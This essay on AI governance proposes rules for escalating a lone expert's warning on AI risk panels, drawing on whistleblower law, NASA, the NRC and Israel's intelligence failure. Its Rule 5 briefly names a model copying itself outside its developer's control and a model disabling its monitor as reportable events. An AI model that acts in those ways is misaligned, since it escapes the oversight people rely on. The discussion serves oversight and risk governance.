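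NASA keeps no central record of formal dissent, so nobody can say how often staff use it or how often they win. More is known about a separate safety reporting system that NASA set up in 1987, after the Challenger disaster. Staff had used that system at least 808 times by 2020, or almost 25 times a year. They post their reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. This anonymity may explain why NASA staff use the system more than NRC staff use the NRC's process. Anonymity protects someone with private information less, though, because colleagues may know that only she could have run the test she describes.

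### A review unit whose warnings changed nothing

Israeli military intelligence has a unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The military created it on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated why Israel failed to anticipate the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

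The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12. Two of these warnings were sent in writing to all senior military and political decision-makers, so the unit's access to leaders was not the problem. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people, and that senior officials treated their existing assumptions about Hamas as beyond question.

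Others had warned too. A paper from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit said that a Hamas attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

Ynetnews reports that the military's own investigations found intelligence failures at every level, including a lack of strategic and tactical warnings. The unit's papers are consistent with this finding because they had not changed the official assessment. Officers explained away five warning signs on the night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Hamas operatives had switched on Israeli SIM cards two days before the attack. Israel National News reports that a team of retired generals later found that the head of military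 intelligence had turned down a request for a meeting to assess what this meant, calling it "unnecessary".

Officials had some reason to discount the unit's warnings, because its job was to disagree. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of assessments are mistaken and the unit challenges 95% of those but also 80% of the correct ones. Its challenge then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to only about 6%. A challenge from an ordinary analyst who disputes 30% of mistaken assessments and 2% of correct ones would raise it to 44%. But four warnings in three weeks may have been far more than the unit usually gave. Officials would have needed a record of its earlier warnings to know how much weight these deserved.

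An obligation to reply in writing would at least have required a named official to say why the evidence was unconvincing. But a reply can be empty. Several former employees told POGO that replies from the US State Department's Dissent Channel, which normally arrive within 60 days, may simply repeat existing policy. An obligation to carry out a quick check is more promising. In this case, holding the assessment meeting would have required some time from a few senior officers. They might still have reached the wrong conclusion, and it is easy to overestimate in hindsight how clear the signs were.

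### What California's law requires of AI companies

California's SB 53 is the main American law on dissent inside AI companies. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

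The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack, 2025). The expert with the pathogen warning could meet this test if she worked for the company, because she can name the laboratory step at which the system helps. An employee who says only that "these systems are becoming dangerous" probably could not meet it.

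Her protection would also depend on her job. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the explicit protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can most likely use the internal channel only to report a breach of the law. An engineer who finds an alarming conversation while fixing a server may have private information but less protection than the safety team. An outside expert on a risk panel is not an employee, so the explicit protection does not cover them.

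The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also send its officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to send that person the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

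These are real obligations, but weaker than the NRC's. A company can report each month that it is still investigating, then close the case without an independent review or an appeal. A warning that arrives just after a quarterly summary may not reach the directors for three months, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

Covered employees can also go to the state's attorney general. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the office must then be able to understand and test a claim that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert. That will help, but one person is unlikely to know enough about both AI and laboratory work to judge the pathogen warning.

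SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a breach of the company's framework as a breach of the law. This doesn't help an employee who thinks the company followed the framework but underestimated the risk.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law, which protects employees from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law does not require the employer to respond to the warning.

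The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for managing serious risks, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code's examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, using anonymous surveys to check that they feel able to raise concerns, and acting appropriately on internal reports.

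This is the only one of the three AI texts that clearly covers differences of judgment. But companies can promote a healthy culture in many ways, and the code does not entitle an individual dissenter to a reasoned reply. The EU's general whistleblower directive gives a firmer right to a response, usually within three months, but it covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, not disagreements about how likely a danger is.

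| Procedure | Breach of law | Catastrophic danger | Difference of judgment | Response to the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Misconduct goes elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Written decision with reasons |
| NASA formal dissent | Not its purpose | Yes | Yes | Decision by a higher manager |
| SB 53 internal channel | Yes | Yes, for certain staff | No | Monthly updates |
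| New York labour law | Yes | Yes | No | None required |
| EU code of practice | Partly | Yes | Yes | No individual right to one |

Suppose an employee estimates a 4% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, while the company's official estimate is 1%. Both have seen the same test results, and the company has broken no rule. This is the most common form of disagreement on a risk panel. If the company would delay the release at 3%, it would release the model under its own estimate but not under the employee's. At the NRC, a comparable disagreement could go to a panel of three. In California, the employee would have to argue that the difference amounts to a specific and substantial danger. The EU's scientific panel could examine such a dispute, but it can send an alert only if a majority of its members agree.

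### Asking outside experts first

An employee at an AI company may not be sure whether what she has seen is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, created a service called Third Opinion for people in this position. It is designed to let them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

Consulting another expert before reporting could prevent some false alarms and give a hesitant specialist the confidence to report a real danger. She might ask a virologist whether novices usually fail at a certain kind of laboratory step and what advice would help them. Even a general question could reveal something hazardous, however, so she would have to word it carefully. An expert who knows only her description can judge whether the mechanism is plausible, but cannot check whether she ran the test properly. The expert's agreement is therefore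 not a second independent warning, and the company has no duty to respond to it.

Psst, another non-profit, offers a "digital safe" where insiders can store what they know, and it looks for others with matching concerns so that nobody has to come forward alone. This may protect people from retaliation, and two separate accounts are usually more convincing than one. But waiting for a match works like a corroboration requirement, so an employee who is the only person to have seen a danger could wait indefinitely.

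## Proposed rules for escalating a single credible concern

The seven rules below are proposals for panels that advise AI companies and regulators. They are meant to get a lone warning examined quickly without making it sufficient grounds for an expensive decision. Some evidence supports each rule, but most of it comes from other fields, and nobody has tested the rules together on an AI risk panel.

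### Rule 1: Ask what the questionnaire omits, and archive the first answers

Before the first round closes, every expert should answer an open question about what serious dangers the questionnaire leaves out or gives them no way to express. The organiser should then ask the panel to rate each suggestion, even if only one person made it.

A rating form can fail to capture an expert's concern, as happened in the Delphi of 272 experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into their 24 categories. Their severity scale also had a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. Experts also struggled to rate harm to AI systems themselves, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covered it. The researchers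 learned of this last problem from the experts' comments, and they warn readers not to treat the low ratings as a sign that the issue is unimportant.

The organiser should also store every first-round answer, with its reasons, before anyone sees feedback. Delphi panellists tend to move towards the group and some drop out, so a warning given in the first round may be missing from the last. Storing the answers takes almost no time or money. On ordinary questions, though, the later answers are usually more accurate.

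### Rule 2: Judge the warning, not the vote

A reviewer should ask four things about a lone warning:

- Does it state a mechanism, meaning the steps by which the harm would happen?
- Did the expert have relevant access or skill?
- Would the harm be severe or hard to reverse?
- What observation would settle the matter?

A warning qualifies for a written reply only if it describes a mechanism and an observation that could test it, because otherwise the reviewer has nothing to check. The expert's access to relevant evidence and the severity of the possible harm help decide how urgent the warning is.

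Access is a better guide than rank, since years of experience predicted accuracy poorly in both the reef study and Dutch breast screening. But nobody has shown that these four questions separate true warnings from false ones, and Andrew Wakefield's warning about the MMR vaccine would have passed all four. A warning that passes is easier to check, but someone still has to check it.

### Rule 3: Let one person trigger a check, and require independent evidence for costly action

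Requiring a second member's support for an investigation will leave most correct warnings unchecked when only one member could have seen the danger. One person should therefore be able to start a check, much as the AI tool in Germany's breast screening programme can.

Costly action, such as cancelling a release, should require independent evidence. That means a new observation by someone other than the dissenter, such as a repeat of her test. A colleague who reads her memo and agrees adds little evidence. If the repeated test confirms the danger, it shouldn't matter that most of the panel still disagrees.

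### Rule 4: Count silence only as far as colleagues could have seen the danger

Each member who did not raise the danger should say what they examined that would have revealed it. If the answer is "nothing", their silence should not count against the warning. This rule rests mainly on probability theory. In the case worked through below, applying it raises the estimated chance that the warning is true from 0.5% to 9%.

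### Rule 5: List in advance the harms for which one report is enough

Drug regulators and the World Health Organization list medical conditions for which a single report starts an inquiry. A similar list for AI might include a novice completing a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help, a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and a model disabling the system that monitors it. A credible report of a listed event would go straight to a test.

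The list should contain only events that rarely have an innocent explanation. If harmless software faults often switch off a company's monitoring, for example, the company should define that event more narrowly or remove it from the list. The panel would have to choose the events by judgment, so it should review the list every year.

### Rule 6: Publish the full distribution, the minority's reasons, the reply and what would reopen the matter

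Readers of the public American estimate on Iraq's weapons could not tell how well informed the dissenters were. A panel can avoid this by publishing a chart of every member's answer, along with the dissenter's reasons in her own words and the reply she received.

It should also publish how the company tested the system. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies present a capability result as a lower bound and disclose the conditions of the test. An outside reader could then notice if the test had left something out.

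Finally, the panel should name the events that would reopen a closed warning. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants generally agreed that new evidence, not just a fixed schedule, should prompt updates to a risk model. Examples included a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. The participants also wanted a record of each assumption and its evidence, which the panel could use to see which closed warnings a new finding affects.

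### Rule 7: Cap the checks, log every outcome and protect the person who warned

A panel should set a yearly limit on time-consuming tests so that weak warnings don't use up the time of the people who run them. It should log every warning, including those it dismisses, and later record whether the danger was real and whether the dissenter's reasons were right. Otherwise most warnings could go unevaluated, as Yoon Loke and colleagues found with suspected drug side effects.

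Employers should not penalise someone for a good-faith warning, even if it turns out to be wrong. Surveys at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest that fear of consequences keeps some staff from using its dissent processes. Companies may need protection too. Workshop participants suggested "safe harbor" rules for companies that disclose a risk before anyone has a way to reduce it, because the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to keep quiet.

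### Four stages, each with its own threshold

A warning should pass through up to four stages. The deadlines are judgments about what a company could manage, and a panel could change them.

| Stage | Owner | Deadline | Evidence standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply | Panel chair, who appoints a reviewer with relevant skill | 5 working days | A mechanism and an observation that would settle the matter |
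| Targeted test | A team that did not produce the disputed evaluation | 3 weeks | The reply has not refuted the mechanism |
| Interim precaution | The company's head of safety | 2 working days after the reply | As for a test, and harm could occur before the result |
| Full action | Chief executive or regulator | 5 working days after the result | Independent evidence |

The interim precaution runs alongside the test and ends when the owner of the final stage decides. If an owner misses a deadline, the warning should go to the company's board and any precaution should stay in place, so that the company can't defeat the procedure by delaying.

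A warning that meets the evidence standard should move to the next stage if

p × A > C

where p is the probability that the warning is true, A is the loss that the step would avoid if it is true, and C is the cost of the step. A should include harm to the public. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive cost while society gets the benefit, so a company that counted only its own losses would do too little.

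A written reply might cost $5,000 in staff time. If the potential loss is $100 million, replying is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents the loss is above one in 20,000, so nobody needs to do this calculation for each warning until the later stages.

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

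### A missing tool: the warning and the reply

Suppose a company is about to release a model that customers can connect to a specialist biology tool. Eleven members of a twelve-person expert panel accept the company's evaluation, which found that the model adds little to the risk of a biological attack. The twelfth, who has used the tool in her own research, says the evaluation understates the risk because the testers did not have the tool. She says that repeating the evaluation with the tool would show whether she is right.

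This complaint is plausible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, has observed that models which fail without tools often succeed in a better set-up. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires testing to match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, and its examples include tools.

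Specialist tools may improve AI models' performance on hazardous biological design tasks. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on such tasks, on a scale where zero is average. The pooled score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when the models had specialist tools and several rounds to use them. Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds, because the comparison without tools was too noisy to separate the two effects. The benchmark also evaluates designs only on a computer, which falls far short of demonstrating a successful attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that such gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability.

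The company confirms in its written reply that its testers did not have the tool, but argues that it would have made little difference. If the reply had shown that they did have it, the warning could have ended there.

The chair now estimates the probability that the warning is true. The figures from here on are invented. Suppose 2% of evaluations like this one miss a serious increase in risk, and an expert with her access would issue a warning in 50% of those cases and 5% of the others. Her warning then multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 2% to 17%.

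Nine of her colleagues say they have never used the tool, so their silence is not evidence either way. The other two have used it, and each would have objected in 30% of cases where the concern was true and 2% of cases where it was false. Their silence lowers the probability that the concern is true to about 9%. If the chair had treated all eleven as if they had used the tool, the probability would have fallen to 0.5%.

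### Is the test worth running?

The chair also needs an estimate of the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The paper gives illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to set a threshold.

Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year, the tool would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and each success would do $100 billion of harm. If the warning is true, the tool would add $1 billion a year in expected harm. Withholding it for a year would avoid 90% of this, or $900 million, and cost $180 million. That is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is true is above 20%, so 9% is too low to justify full action.

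A targeted test costs $300,000. It would detect 80% of real dangers and wrongly confirm 10% of false warnings. If the company withholds the tool after a positive result, it gains a net $720 million when the warning is true and loses $180 million when it is false. If the warning has a 9% chance of being true, the company should run the test, because the expected gain from true positives is about $52 million and the expected cost of false positives and the test is about $17 million.

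The test would be worthwhile at any probability between about 3% and 53%. If the chair had counted every silence as evidence against the concern, the probability would have been 0.5%, and the company would not have run the test.

The lower limit may be too strict. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual thresholds lead to too little testing when a test gives a graded result instead of a yes or no. The best cut-off then depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Most AI evaluations give a score, so the test team should choose the pass mark with the 9% in mind, before it sees any results.

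The company must also decide whether to offer the tool during the three weeks of testing. Most customers would wait that long, so a delay would cost only $4 million. If the warning is true and the risk is spread evenly over the year, a delay would avoid about $52 million of expected loss. With a 9% chance that the warning is true, that is worth about $4.9 million, slightly more than the delay would cost, so the company should delay the tool. The rest of the model can go on sale as planned.

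### If the test confirms the warning

Suppose the test team repeats the evaluation with the tool and the model's score crosses the danger mark. This result is eight times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, so the probability that the warning is true rises to about 45%. Withholding the tool now avoids an expected loss of $409 million and costs $180 million. The result is also independent evidence, because a separate team observed it. The chief executive withholds the tool while the company works on safeguards, such as offering it only to vetted laboratories.

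The company would be acting on a probability below 50%, but AI companies have taken precautions without proof before. Anterola and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, though it said it had no definitive evidence.

The team should test both the model alone and people using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test of novices only could have underestimated the models. All the tasks were done on computers, so even a large gain would not show whether people could do the physical work.

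### If the test does not confirm it

If the score stays below the danger mark, the probability falls to about 2.3%, close to its level before the warning. Withholding the tool would then cost $180 million to avoid an expected $20 million in losses, so the company ends the delay and offers the tool. The panel publishes the warning, the reply and the result, and agrees to reopen the matter if the tool or the model improves substantially.

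This dismissal depends on the quality of the test. If the test could detect only 20% of real dangers, a negative result would leave the probability at 8.5%, which is still high enough to justify a short delay while the team designs a better test.

The dissenter might ask for a laboratory trial instead, but even a large trial can be inconclusive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested about a 1.4-fold gain, also with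 wide uncertainty. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about much stronger models.

Both outcomes also depend on the estimated loss. If it were $100 million instead of $1 billion, withholding the tool for a year would not be worthwhile even if the warning were certainly true. If it were $10 billion, withholding the tool would be worthwhile even after the negative test. The panel should therefore publish its estimates of the loss and the probability, and show how the decision changes across a reasonable range of both.

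### Too many warnings, or dishonest ones

A right to a reply would probably not flood the panel. If twelve members assess 50 systems a year and each wrongly flags 2% of them, the panel will receive about 12 false warnings a year, and replying to them all would cost $60,000. Tests are more expensive, so the panel might cap them at six a year, for a total of $1.8 million, and rank the candidates by expected loss avoided per dollar. Reports of listed harms should be exempt from the cap.

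A cap will sometimes postpone a test that should have gone ahead. If the queue stays full for six months, the log can help the panel decide whether to raise the cap or ask for better evidence. Only panel members and staff whose identity the chair can confirm should have the right to a reply, because anyone can now use AI to write hundreds of plausible warnings.

Some warnings will be strategic. For example, a consultant to a rival company might want to delay a competitor. Suppose this person would raise the alarm in 50% of cases where the concern is true and 40% of cases where it is false. The warning would raise the probability from 2% to only 2.5%, which is too low to justify a test in the example above. Panel members should therefore declare their interests, and the chair should take them into account when estimating the probability.

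But a person with a bad motive can still have good evidence. If the consultant supplies a recording of the model giving dangerous help, the reviewer should judge the recording. Companies can act strategically too, by refusing access to the system or the tool. A company that refuses an inexpensive test without a good reason should have to keep the precaution in place.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

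The formula p × A > C has a well-known weakness. Someone can claim that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $80 million, which would appear to justify many tests. Someone else could claim with equal confidence that delaying the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a cure that would save everyone.

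The evidence standard is meant to keep a warning from qualifying for a test only because the harm it describes is large. A claim about the size of a harm does not make the harm more likely, so the chair should raise the probability only for an observation that would be more likely if the warning were true than if it were false. If the dissenter can't name one, the warning doesn't qualify, however many lives are said to be at stake. This is a practical rule and does not settle how a rational person should treat tiny probabilities.

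Ignoring every small probability would be a mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm is an expected loss of $1 billion, and engineers routinely guard against risks with probabilities that low. A panel can take such an estimate seriously if others can check the steps used to reach it.

### Delay and dangerous details

Even with these deadlines, a warning that goes through every stage could take about five weeks. If the model could help doctors or researchers, a delay also harms people, and the decision should account for that harm. The precaution should therefore be as narrow as possible. In the worked case, the company delays one tool and releases everything else.

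A lone expert could still cause a series of short delays by raising a new objection each time the last one fails, so the chair should treat a repeated warning as new only if it comes with new evidence. A company that wants to avoid delay can show the panel its evaluation plan before testing begins, when adding a missing tool is much easier.

Publishing a warning about biological risks can also give dangerous information to the people the panel is worried about. The workshop participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. In the worked case, the public notice could say that the evaluation left out a relevant tool, without naming the tool or the tasks. Only the reviewer and the test team would see the full warning.

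Secrecy can also hide a weak reply, so someone outside the company should be able to read both versions. The workshop participants suggested an independent body to receive sensitive reports. They compared it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

### A lower tier for the EU's scientific panel

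The EU's scientific panel has had its full 60 members since June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel could adopt much of this procedure while keeping its majority rule for formal alerts. Requiring broad support for an alert is reasonable because an alert can have serious consequences for a company.

The regulation lets any member start preparing an alert, and allows the panel to add "more specific procedures" in its own rules. The panel could add a "notice of concern" that one member can send to the chair. A notice would not count as an alert, and the panel would keep the company's name confidential. The notice could contain the same information as an alert, including the relevant facts and reasons (ai-act-law.eu), so the member could turn it into a draft alert if the evidence grew stronger.

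The chair would ask two members with relevant skills to reply to the notice within ten working days. Members already have a duty to respond to the chair's requests and to meet deadlines in the panel's rules. After the reply, the member who filed the notice could drop it, seek the two allies needed to request a hearing, or ask the AI Office to consider a test. The AI Office could refuse, but the panel's rules could call for it to give reasons. Only a majority could turn the notice into a formal alert.

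If each of the 60 members wrongly flagged 2% of harmless models, the panel would receive an average of 1.2 false notices per model. For 20 models a year, that is 24 notices, or 96 person-days of work if two members spend two days replying to each. This is affordable, but the European Commission's regulation allows payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Unless the AI Office agreed to request these replies, members would have to write them unpaid.

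The AI Office would also need to approve the change, through its role in the panel's secretariat. The panel must review its rules at least every two years, so it could try a lower tier and later change or drop it. The panel can also meet to discuss urgent subjects. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. A similar meeting could consider notices that can't wait for the next regular meeting.

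This lower tier would not give a lone member access to a company's confidential documents. A third of the panel's members must support a request for those, and the panel's own rules can't override that requirement. A well-argued notice and an expert reply might help to win their support.
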